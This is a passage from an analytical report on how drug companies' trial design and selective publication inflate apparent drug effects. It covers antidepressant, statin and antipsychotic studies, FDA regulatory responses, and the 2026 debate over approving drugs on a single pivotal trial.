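The evidence on selective publication is more direct. A company seeking approval for a drug must report all its phase II and III trials to the FDA, so researchers can compare the FDA's complete set with what appeared in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) does this for four newer antidepressants and compares the results with those for 12 older ones that Turner's group examined in 2008. The effects in the table are differences from placebo, in standard deviations of patients' depression scores.

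| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2004) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

For the older drugs, the FDA judged about half of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published in a journal, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Most of the others were either left unpublished or presented in journals as successes. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that 23 of the 74 trials remained unpublished, ranging from none of the fluoxetine trials to 67 percent of the bupropion trials. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought these drugs about a third more effective than the FDA's data showed.

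Reporting of the newer drugs was better but still uneven. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones. Six negative trials were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a paper that pooled their results. That paper did not use the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, and it reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials by the planned method, they found an effect of 0.10 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the trials had not shown that the drug worked.

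The inflation of 0.05 for the newer drugs is less certain than the 0.10 for the older ones. It disappears when Turner and colleagues include only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But those doses did well in trials, so this check leaves out many of the results that a company would most want to hide. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013.

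These comparisons show that companies' unfavorable results were missing from the published literature and that this made their drugs look better. They include no independent trials, so they can't show how much of the sponsors' advantage comes from those missing results. The FDA's figures also reflect the effects of trial design, because companies designed the trials.

### How much could unpublished trials explain?

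Selective publication gives sponsors an advantage over other researchers only if sponsors favor good results more strongly when they publish. Oostrom could check this because she had data on 77 unpublished trials. About 85 percent of arms were in published trials, whether or not a company sponsored them. But when a sponsored drug did one standard deviation better, its trial was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For drugs without a sponsor, the increase was 3 points and not statistically significant.

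She then recalculated the sponsorship effect with unpublished trials included. To estimate how many trials were missing, she counted 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Her sample had results for 23 percent of them. Based on that share, she considered three scenarios.

| Unpublished trials added | Arms in the analysis | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 77 known trials once | 1,412 | 20% |
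| Each known trial four times | 2,003 | about 50% |
| Each known trial 19 times, to make the whole sample four times as large | 4,958 | about 90% |

Only the 20 percent figure relies solely on trials that somebody has seen. The 90 percent scenario uses 77 trials to represent more than 1,400. It assumes that the unseen trials resemble the known ones, and that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s left as large a share unpublished as they did after 2005. The known trials were found through company disclosures, regulators' files and information requests, so the rest could easily be different. Some registered trials also never recruit enough patients to produce a result. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns of large standard errors.

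Her best supporting evidence is that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began requiring preregistration. Since July 2005, a group of leading medical journals has agreed to publish new trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling patients. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before the change and about 0.07 afterwards, a statistically significant drop. Among trials on ClinicalTrials.gov it was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide because only 12 percent of the sample was registered there. The drop is consistent with selective publication, because registration makes a failure harder to hide but does not stop a company from choosing a convenient dose.

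The drop does not prove that registration was responsible. The effect declined gradually, while norms about openness were also changing, and in 2007 Congress required companies to report results. Oostrom accepts that she can't fully separate these influences. But most of them also work by making failures public, so missing results still seem to be a major cause of the effect.

### The design choices that Oostrom could measure

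In some trials, the design does seem to have suited the company. Oostrom describes a 2001 Pfizer trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression that competed with one of Pfizer's own drugs. The trial found that the herb did not work for major depression, but an earlier independent review had found it better than placebo in mild to moderately severe cases. Critics objected that Pfizer had tested the herb on seriously depressed patients, whom even its advocates didn't expect it to help. Both findings could be correct, since the herb may work only for less severe depression.

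Across her whole sample, Oostrom found little sign of such choices. When companies and others tested the same pair of drugs, their trials were similar in size, length, dose, dropout rate and how ill the patients were at the start, though sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients. Adjusting for all the trial and patient characteristics reduced the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16.

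She also asked whether sponsors chose the conditions in which their own drugs tend to do well. For each drug, she estimated how features such as dose and severity related to its results, then used those estimates to predict each arm's result from its features alone. The predicted results were better for sponsored arms by only 0.006 standard deviations, or 4 percent of the sponsorship effect.

The confidence interval around that 4 percent runs from −38 to 45 percent, so "design explains 4 percent" is much too precise a summary. At the lower end, sponsors' choices would have hurt their own drugs' results, and at the upper end, they would explain almost half of the effect. Oostrom also filled gaps in the data with averages, which can hide real differences. Almost half of the arms, for example, had no figure for the share of women. She had no measures of other features that might matter, including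 patients' other illnesses, their willingness to take the tablets and how closely doctors monitored them. She also could not tell from her averages whether a trial had enrolled people whom the rival drug had already failed to help, which Heres and colleagues suspected in some antipsychotic trials.

A larger limit is that Oostrom's method largely excludes the effects of choosing a comparator and an endpoint, which the last two sections described. She compares trials of the same two drugs, so her estimate leaves out any advantage that a company gains by choosing a weak comparator. If venlafaxine's maker avoided a strong rival and tested the drug only against weaker ones, none of that advantage would appear in the 0.17. She also uses one standard outcome for each type of drug, which for antidepressants is the share of patients who respond after about eight weeks. Her estimate therefore leaves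 out any advantage from picking a flattering endpoint, even if that endpoint might do a great deal to persuade doctors.

Oostrom examined the choice of comparison treatment separately in her *Online Appendix*. She rated each treatment by its results in other trials, and found that the same drug was tested against a treatment 0.13 standard deviations weaker when its maker sponsored the trial. Her main estimate is 0.17 on the same scale, so choosing the comparison may help sponsors nearly as much as everything included in that estimate. Some of this advantage may be fair, because the comparison can be a placebo, and the FDA recommends placebo trials for antidepressants.

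### How statin makers could win without biased trials

Findings about trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, depend heavily on what researchers hold fixed. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007), by Lisa Bero and three colleagues, examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or a different drug. According to *Drug company funding of drug trials greatly influences outcome*, a summary from their university, UCSF, when a trial's results favoured the test drug, that drug's maker was about 20 times as likely as the comparator's maker to have funded the trial. When the conclusions favoured the test drug, its maker was about 35 times as likely to have funded the trial.

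Adjusting for blinding, sample size and other features did not remove the pattern. Bero and her colleagues thought companies might have compared unequal doses, left bad results unpublished or published good ones more than once. About a third of the trials named no funder, so the figures depend on the trials that named one.

*Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) disputed that this pattern was a sign of biased results. It combined 183 statin trials, 146 of them industry-sponsored, in a network meta-analysis that estimated the effect of each statin at each dose. After accounting for statin and dose, the average difference in LDL ("bad") cholesterol between industry-sponsored trials and the rest was 1.8 mg/dL, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from about −11 to 8. The paper concluded that the earlier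 findings are explained by real differences in how much each statin and dose lowers cholesterol.

Both studies can be right. Suppose statin A lowers LDL cholesterol by 40 percent at a low dose and 50 percent at a high one, while statin B lowers it by 30 and 45 percent. If each maker tests its own high dose against the other drug's low dose, A wins its maker's trial by 50 percent to 30, and B wins its maker's trial by 45 percent to 40. Anyone who counted wins would find that the sponsor's drug won both times. A statistical model that adjusted for drug and dose would show no bias, because each drug had the effect expected at its dose. An independent laboratory that repeated either trial would get the same result.

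Naci and colleagues therefore have good evidence that companies did not greatly distort the measured effects of their statins. Because their model adjusts for dose, it can't rule out that companies chose doses that favored their own drugs. They also compared trial designs and found that about 44 percent of sponsored trials used a placebo or other untreated control group, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Of the 35 different comparisons in trials without industry funding, 31 also appeared in sponsored trials. This overlap makes it unlikely that companies used a separate set of comparisons, but it does not show whether each company more often used the comparisons that favored its own drug.

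The difference from psychiatry may also be due to how outcomes are measured. A laboratory measures cholesterol in a blood sample, while a psychiatrist or psychologist rates depression by observing the patient, which leaves more room for judgement. Oostrom suggests that sponsorship may matter more with such subjective scales.

### How much can we attribute to design?

For psychiatric drugs, the best-supported design effect is the choice of weaker comparators. Oostrom's data are compatible with other design choices explaining anywhere from none to nearly half of the remaining gap. Unpublished results are the better-supported cause of that remaining gap, because Turner and colleagues found trials that companies had failed to publish, and because the gap shrank as trial registration spread. For statins, unequal doses could explain the whole pattern that Bero and her colleagues found, but nobody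 in this dispute has shown how much of it they do explain.

None of these studies shows what companies gain by choosing favourable endpoints, because Oostrom and Naci and colleagues each used fixed outcomes. They also don't show how much of Cochrane's 1.27 comes from each of the three causes. Even a finding that sponsored and independent trials agree at the same dose doesn't rule out trial design as a cause. A company that picks a weak comparator can publish every result accurately and still get favourable results more often than its drug merits.

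## What have regulators done, and has it worked?

Honest reporting can't make up for a weak comparator, so regulators have also set limits on how companies design trials. They still nearly always let the company design the trial. Most of these rules restrict only one or two design choices, and some work much better than others.

### What counts as an adequate trial

Congress set the standard of "adequate and well-controlled" trials in 1962. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists what a trial needs to meet it: a control group, a sound way to select patients and assign their treatment, measures against bias such as blinding, a reliable endpoint and a suitable analysis. The control can be a placebo, another dose of the same drug, no treatment, an active treatment or a historical control, usually patients treated before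 the trial.

Poor conduct can disqualify a trial with a good design. The FDA gives the example of a placebo-controlled trial whose endpoint is how far patients walk in six minutes. If the drug's effects let patients know they are taking it, they may try harder.

This standard removed many useless drugs. After 1962 the FDA asked panels of outside experts to review the drugs already on sale. By 1984 the agency had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

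The standard does much less to prevent weak comparators, because an outdated drug can still provide a valid comparison. The cancer drug approvals that Hilal and colleagues faulted for their comparators had all met the legal test. In the 2026 draft, the FDA recommends a control arm that reflects the current standard of care, exclusions only where science justifies them, and a clinical endpoint rather than a surrogate where feasible. But the agency explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, which a company may ignore if it can satisfy the law another way.

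### Agreeing on the design in advance

A company can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, a procedure that Congress wrote into law in 1997. The company submits the protocol of a planned pivotal trial with specific questions, which the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. The two can agree on the comparator, the endpoint, the patients and the analysis. After the trial begins, neither can change the agreed terms unless both consent in writing or the FDA identifies a new scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The procedure helps only if the company requests it and the FDA notices what is wrong with the design.

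Amarin, the maker of a purified fish oil called Vascepa, had such an agreement for its ANCHOR trial. The endpoint was the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in people already taking statins. The trial succeeded in 2011. But large trials of other drugs that improved blood fats were failing to show fewer heart attacks in people on statins. In October 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement because it no longer trusted triglycerides as a surrogate.

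Amarin was already running REDUCE-IT, a larger trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and related events and also had a special protocol assessment. In 2018 the investigators reported these events in 17 percent of patients on Vascepa and 22 percent of those on placebo. But the placebo contained mineral oil, and LDL cholesterol rose in the patients who took it, so critics suspected that the oil had harmed them. The FDA decided that any such harm was too small to explain the benefit. The special protocol assessment, agreed years earlier, had not prevented a serious dispute about the placebo.

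The European Medicines Agency offers companies scientific advice on the same questions, but the advice binds neither side. Companies that follow it have won approval more often than those that don't. This is weak evidence that the advice improves trials, because a company with a strong drug and plenty of money can more easily afford the trial that the agency recommends. A higher approval rate also doesn't show that the trials were designed to answer fairer questions.

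### The Moderna influenza vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA objected to the comparator in a trial that had already finished. Moderna had applied to sell mRNA-1010, a seasonal flu vaccine, after testing it against an approved standard-dose vaccine in more than 40,000 adults aged 50 and over. The FDA's vaccine division, headed by Vinay Prasad, refused to review the application. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the division wrote that the comparator did not reflect "the best-available standard of care."

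Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, replied that the comparator was an FDA-approved vaccine and that the company had agreed on the study with the same division before starting it. About a week later the FDA reversed its decision and agreed to review the vaccine, on condition that Moderna run another study in older adults once the vaccine was on sale.

The FDA had a reasonable scientific point about older people. Since 2022, American vaccine advisers have preferred stronger flu vaccines for people aged 65 and over. In an earlier trial in this age group, people given a high-dose vaccine had about 24 percent fewer flu cases than those given the standard dose. In Moderna's own trial, people given its vaccine had about 27 percent fewer cases than those given the standard dose. The two trials covered different flu seasons, so their figures can't show which vaccine is better, which an older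 person choosing between them would need to know.

Moderna also had good reason to complain. A regulator should reject a comparator before tens of thousands of people volunteer for the trial, and a company has less reason to consult the regulator if it can't rely on what it is told. The eventual compromise kept the original comparator for the first decision and left the harder question to a later study.

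### Registration and the duty to report results

Preregistration commits researchers to an endpoint and makes it harder to hide a whole trial. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Under a 2007 law, whoever is responsible for a drug trial beyond the earliest phase must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must generally post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main endpoint, though they can delay this for a product the FDA hasn't yet approved. The registry also records the comparator and dose, but no one at the registry judges whether they are fair.

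The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, which Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published in 2015. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the public body that sponsored CAST.

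| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Researchers had registered all of the later trials beforehand, but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin think registration is the most likely cause of the drop in success rate, because it kept researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If they had been able to present those outcomes as the main ones, the later success rate could have looked much like the earlier one.

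Two other explanations fit the data poorly. The share of trials with a placebo changed little, and trials with some industry money were no more likely than the rest to find a benefit. Improvement in ordinary care is harder to dismiss. By 2000 many heart patients were taking statins and better blood pressure drugs, which left less for a new treatment to add. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first, and companies may have kept the best drugs for their own trials. Because the registered trials are exactly the later ones, these 55 trials can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000.

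The study is also limited to trials run by a public institute rather than by drug companies. It suggests that registration restrains a temptation that academic researchers share with companies. The closest evidence for company trials is Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration, but that finding has a similar problem with timing.

Registration can't prevent researchers from changing their endpoints if nobody compares the paper with the registry. *COMPare* (2019), by Ben Goldacre and colleagues, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. In the others, researchers had left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about these discrepancies, but the editors declined to publish many of the letters.

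Reporting of results has been poor too. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41 percent had results on the registry by the legal deadline, and 36 percent had none at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any at that time. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021.

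More recent data suggest that delays remain common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies of drugs that the FDA approved as new between 2016 and 2024. Sponsors took more than a year on average to post results. We can't infer from this average how many broke the law, because the law doesn't cover some studies and permits delays for others, and a few very late reports can raise an average considerably.

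### Checking the company's analysis

The FDA usually asks for each patient's data, and its statisticians repeat the company's analysis. This limits how far a company can choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. European regulators have mostly relied on companies' own analyses, though in 2022 they began a pilot that uses patient-level data.

CLASS, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib, shows what this checking can catch. The CLASS paper, published in a leading medical journal in 2000, reported that patients on celecoxib had fewer ulcer problems over six months than patients on older painkillers. The FDA had results for a longer period, which showed no clear advantage in serious ulcer complications, and it kept the ulcer warning on the drug's label. Doctors who read the paper but not the FDA's review saw only the better result.

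Turner's comparison of antidepressant trials shows the same gap on a larger scale, with the FDA's estimates of the drugs' effects consistently lower than those in journals. Access to the data therefore gives regulators a more accurate answer, but that answer may not reach doctors. Access also can't fix a trial that gave the comparator drug at too low a dose.

### Choosing a dose for cancer drugs

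Cancer researchers traditionally looked for the highest dose that patients could tolerate and used it in larger trials. This made sense for older chemotherapy, where a higher dose usually killed more cancer cells. Many newer drugs block a particular protein, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose mostly adds side effects.

In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus to change this practice. The agency now recommends that companies compare several doses before the pivotal trial, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them. The project covers the dose of the new drug, because that is what the company wants to sell, but not the dose of the comparator, which was the problem in the haloperidol trials.

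Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib helped draw attention to the problem. The FDA approved it in 2021 at 960 mg a day but ordered Amgen to compare that dose with 240 mg. Tumours shrank in 33 percent of patients on the high dose and 25 percent on the low dose, with roughly 100 patients in each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was about −4 to 20 percentage points, so the trial couldn't show whether the higher dose was better. Patients on the higher dose also had more digestive side effects, but the FDA left the dose at 960 mg.

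A trial big enough to find the best dose may need several hundred patients, which few companies want to recruit before they know whether the drug works. Project Optimus has probably made companies think harder about dose, but it is too early to know whether patients are getting better doses as a result.

### Confirmatory trials

For a long time, a company had little reason to hurry with the confirmatory trial required after an accelerated approval. The drug was already on sale, and a failed trial could only hurt the company.

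Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results released in 2019 from a confirmatory trial in about 1,700 women showed that 11.0 percent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those on placebo. The company contested attempts to withdraw the drug, which stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The agency can now require that one be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It can also set deadlines, and companies must report their progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when its confirmatory trial fails or the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

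The FDA first completed the new procedure in February 2024, for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. It had approved the drug in 2021, but patients in the confirmatory trial then appeared to die sooner on Pepaxto than on the comparator. The withdrawal came three years after approval, compared with 12 for Makena. That is encouraging, but Pepaxto was an easy case because there was evidence of possible harm and the company had already stopped selling it in the United States.

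The 2022 law mainly governs when companies run confirmatory trials, which the companies still design. Sotorasib's confirmatory trial compared it with chemotherapy, and patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. Patients on sotorasib went 5.6 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 4.5 months on chemotherapy, but they did not live longer. More patients in the chemotherapy group left the trial early. The FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that the 1.1-month difference could not be reliably interpreted, and in December 2023 the agency refused full approval and ordered a new trial. The drug kept its accelerated approval.

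### The arithmetic of one trial and two

For decades the FDA read the law's plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept a single trial together with "confirmatory evidence" from elsewhere, such as trials in a related disease. The FDA came to use this option often, especially for cancer and rare diseases. Roughly 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs in the past five years were approved on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026).

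On 18 February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for all new drugs. They announced it in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026).

They acknowledge the statistical argument for two trials. A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a conventional trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. To pass two, it has to be lucky twice:

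0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000.

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the trials fail independently. Luck in recruiting patients is independent from one trial to the next, but two trials with the same design share its faults. In the earlier example, an inert blood pressure pill passed 76 percent of the time in a non-inferiority trial whose patients responded weakly to the established drug. If the company runs that trial twice, the pill passes both times in about 58 percent of cases (0.76 × 0.76).

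Usually nobody knows whether a design has such a fault, so suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it does. The table shows how many useless drugs out of 10,000 would pass under different assumptions.

| | One trial | Two trials of the same design | Two trials whose designs have faults independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a fault | 250 | 6 | 6 |
| A 10% chance of a fault in each design | 985 | 583 | 97 |

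A second trial removes about 90 percent of the useless drugs that passed the first if the two designs are independent, but only about 40 percent if they are identical. FDA likewise warns in its 2026 draft that precise replication leaves both trials open to the same bias, and says that two different trials may be more persuasive. But the same company designs both trials. If it prefers weak comparators, it may choose one in each, and the faults won't be independent even though the protocols differ.

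The figure of 6 also holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five and needs two successes, a useless drug will succeed about 59 times in 10,000. This matters for conditions such as depression, where the FDA judged only about half of the trials of older antidepressants positive. A regulator can correct for this by also counting the failed trials, which the FDA says it does.

### The case for one trial

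Prasad and Makary argue mainly that companies no longer test random substances. Before a large trial, researchers usually know what a drug does in the body and have seen its effects on blood tests or tumours. A drug that reaches a pivotal trial is therefore more likely to work than an inert pill, and fewer of the drugs that pass will be useless.

The size of this effect depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. If half of them do, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, about 2.7 percent of the drugs that pass one trial will be useless. If only a tenth work, the figure is 20 percent. A second independent trial would reduce that to less than 1 percent, though it would also wrongly reject some working drugs that had passed the first. So the argument is good for a drug that corrects a known genetic defect but poor for one that treats a disease scientists barely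 understand. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that the usual 2.5 percent threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when there is little prior reason to expect the drug to work.

Prasad and Makary also argue that the number of trials matters less than their quality. If the comparator is substandard and the endpoint dubious, they write, even four trials can lead to a wrong conclusion. Prasad had studied this problem for years and co-wrote Hilal's count of weak comparators, which the article cites. He and Makary expect reviewers to examine one trial more closely than they could two. They add that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so dropping one would save money and time.

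They are right that two trials with the same weak comparator give false reassurance, but that is a better reason to make the second trial different than to drop it. The FDA could also examine each trial closely and insist on a strong comparator while still requiring two. Their example of a drug that needed no second trial is imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. A drug with so large an effect would almost certainly have passed another trial, so it is a poor guide to drugs with small effects, for which a second trial is most useful.

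The argument about savings is more convincing. Delay also harms patients when a drug works, and a second trial gives half of its volunteers a treatment that doctors may already believe is worse. Prasad and Makary would still require more trials for some drugs, including those with an unclear mechanism or an endpoint that is short-term, unstable or a surrogate. If applied strictly, these exceptions would cover many trials for depression, pain and high blood pressure.

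### What the critics say

Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace for *It's Official* (2026) that second studies can be important because he has worked on products that did very well in one study and less well in the next. Deva Puranam, a former quality executive at the drug maker Viatris, fears that companies and regulators will mistake outlying results for breakthroughs. He would accept a single trial if it were larger and more diverse, and if studies after approval were enforceable.

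Grossman also objects to the change in who has to make the argument. A company used to have to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough, but under the new default, one trial is enough unless the FDA asks for another, as he explained in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. This change could matter more than the formal standard, because an official who is unsure will often leave the default alone.

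Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, thinks the change makes scientific sense. She expects it to have little effect on drugs for cancer and rare diseases, where single trials were already normal, and more on drugs for common diseases. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, points out that one trial may not be enough to show all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol, which millions of people may take.

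The evidence so far doesn't show how much harm the old exceptions did. Kaplan found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one. But he didn't track which drugs later failed, and drugs approved on one trial often treat diseases for which a second would be hard to run. A direct test would take drugs for similar diseases and compare how often later trials contradicted approvals based on one trial and approvals based on two.

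### Does the one-trial default still stand?

It probably never existed as a formal FDA policy. An FDA rule forbids officials from using journal articles to announce new expectations to the public for the first time, according to the International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures*. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad has also left the agency.

In June the FDA published revised draft guidance on substantial evidence, which treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine option. A company can either combine an ordinary trial with strong evidence from related trials, or run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early research. The FDA expects a highly persuasive trial to have a control arm that reflects current American care and an endpoint that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible illness. If reviewers insist on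 this, a company would have to give up some of its freedom over the design to use the shorter route.

However, confirmatory evidence can have the same fault as the trial it supports. Before CAST, evidence that one drug suppressed extra heartbeats would have seemed to confirm the value of another drug that did the same, even though both drugs increased deaths.

Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the new default. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), says it does and thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no explicit endorsement of a default. The second reading is closer to the text, in which the FDA leaves the choice to a judgement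 about all the evidence and lists reasons to ask for another trial.

In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, answered a complaint from Representative Diana DeGette about policies announced in journals. According to her statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the FDA replied that the announcements she had asked about were not guidance and did not communicate its policy. The FDA explicitly disowned an earlier article by Makary and Prasad, not the one on single trials, but it referred companies only to its guidance database for statements of policy. The letter was not public, and according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026), this left companies and patients in a quandary.

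The guidance was still a draft in late August, with comments open until 22 September. Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and the government has named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. A company planning a trial in late 2026 can still propose a single pivotal trial, as companies have been able to since 1997, but it therefore can't treat the February article as a promise that the FDA will accept one.

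## What happens when someone other than the sponsor designs the trial?

The FDA can object to a company's design but seldom supplies its own. Some public bodies have designed whole trials themselves, mostly to answer questions that no company had a reason to ask. Some health systems leave the trial to the company but decide what the new drug has to be compared with.

### An older drug against four newer ones

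In the early 2000s the newer antipsychotics had about 90 percent of the American market. They cost roughly ten times as much as the older drugs, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2005). Companies had often compared them with high doses of haloperidol, an older drug, or with each other in trials that gave contradictory results. No maker stood to gain from testing its drug against a cheap older one at a moderate dose.

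NIMH paid for that test, called CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness). It was the largest study NIMH had ever funded, according to *NIMH Launches Major Study Of Antipsychotic Effectiveness*. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reports the main results. Between 2001 and 2004, 57 American clinics randomly assigned 1,493 patients to the older drug perphenazine or to one of four newer drugs, for up to 18 months. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

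NIMH had opened the protocol to public comment, and a committee of scientists, health administrators and patient advocates had criticised it. The companies donated the drugs, and each advised on the dose of its own. They had no other part in the design, analysis or interpretation. Heres and colleagues later recommended that company trials get the same kind of advice on doses.

The researchers chose perphenazine over haloperidol, the usual comparator, because it has milder side effects. They also kept its dose between 8 and 32 mg a day to limit the movement disorders that may have biased earlier comparisons. Patients could join even if they had other illnesses or took other medicines.

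The endpoint was the time until a patient stopped taking the assigned drug for any reason. Patients with schizophrenia often change drugs because the drug isn't working or they can't stand its side effects. Lieberman and colleagues wanted a single measure to reflect both, as judged by patients and doctors.

| Drug | Patients analysed | Stopped within 18 months | Median time to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
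| Olanzapine | 330 | 64% | 9.2 months |
| Perphenazine | 257 | 75% | 5.6 months |
| Risperidone | 333 | 74% | 4.8 months |
| Quetiapine | 329 | 82% | 4.6 months |
| Ziprasidone | 183 | 79% | 3.5 months |

Patients stayed on olanzapine significantly longer than on quetiapine or risperidone. They also stayed on it longer than on perphenazine, but the p-value of 0.021 narrowly missed the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers had set to account for multiple comparisons. Olanzapine also caused the most weight gain. About 30 percent of patients on it gained more than 7 percent of their body weight, compared with 7 to 16 percent of patients on the other drugs.

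Perphenazine did about as well as three of the newer drugs. Ratings of movement disorders did not differ significantly between the groups, although 8 percent of patients on perphenazine stopped taking it because of such problems, compared with 2 to 4 percent on the newer drugs.

In *The NIMH-CATIE Schizophrenia Study* (2011), the investigators recall that they had expected perphenazine to do worse than the newer drugs. That makes the result more credible, since people seldom design a trial, even unconsciously, to contradict their own expectations.

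### Was perphenazine really as good?

*Clinical Trials Design Lessons From the CATIE Study* (2009) argues that CATIE could not show that the drugs were equivalent. The researchers had designed it to find differences, and a trial that finds no significant difference may be too small. A simple trial of two drugs would need about 270 patients per drug to detect the 12-point difference in stopping rates that the researchers were looking for, and about 362 per drug to show equivalence. They assigned only 261 patients to perphenazine and were making ten comparisons between drugs across dozens of clinics.

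The perphenazine group was small for an ethical reason. Older antipsychotics such as perphenazine can cause tardive dyskinesia, a lasting movement disorder, so the researchers did not give perphenazine to the 231 patients who already had the disorder. They also left these patients out when comparing perphenazine with the newer drugs, which kept the comparison fair but made it smaller. Ziprasidone had even fewer patients because the researchers added it only after about 40 percent of the trial's patients had enrolled.

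The investigators accept the point about size but reply that any difference they missed must be small. Their published figures allow a rough check. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients stopped two drugs, was 1.00 for risperidone against perphenazine, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.23. If 75 percent of patients stop perphenazine within 18 months and the ratio stays constant, the share who stop risperidone lies between

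1 − 0.25^0.82 ≈ 68% and 1 − 0.25^1.23 ≈ 82%.

Risperidone might keep about 7 more patients in every 100 on treatment than perphenazine would, but probably not 12. For quetiapine, the best case is about 3 more. As its critics say, CATIE did not test equivalence against a margin fixed beforehand, but it did limit how large an advantage these two drugs could plausibly have. Olanzapine's advantage could be up to 17 patients in every 100, so CATIE doesn't prove that perphenazine is as good as olanzapine.

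The doses were also open to dispute, even though each maker had advised on the dose of its own drug. Patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 mg a day, compared with 14 mg in ordinary American practice, while the risperidone dose was close to the usual one. In MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, Henry Nasrallah, a psychiatrist who disclosed funding from several of the makers, points out that doctors generally consider 20 mg of olanzapine equivalent to 6 mg of risperidone or 800 mg of quetiapine. Patients in CATIE took about a third less risperidone and quetiapine than that, which could explain part of olanzapine's lead over them.

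Dosing is a weaker explanation for perphenazine's good result, because its dose was low too. Patients averaged 20.8 mg, while doctors had once commonly prescribed 36 to 64 mg. But the low dose probably did reduce perphenazine's side effects, so a doctor who went back to the old doses could not expect as few movement disorders as CATIE found.

Olanzapine had another possible advantage. Because 22 percent of the patients were already taking it when they enrolled, nearly a quarter of those assigned to it didn't have to change drugs. But the pattern of results was the same when Essock and colleagues left out everyone who had stayed on their old drug.

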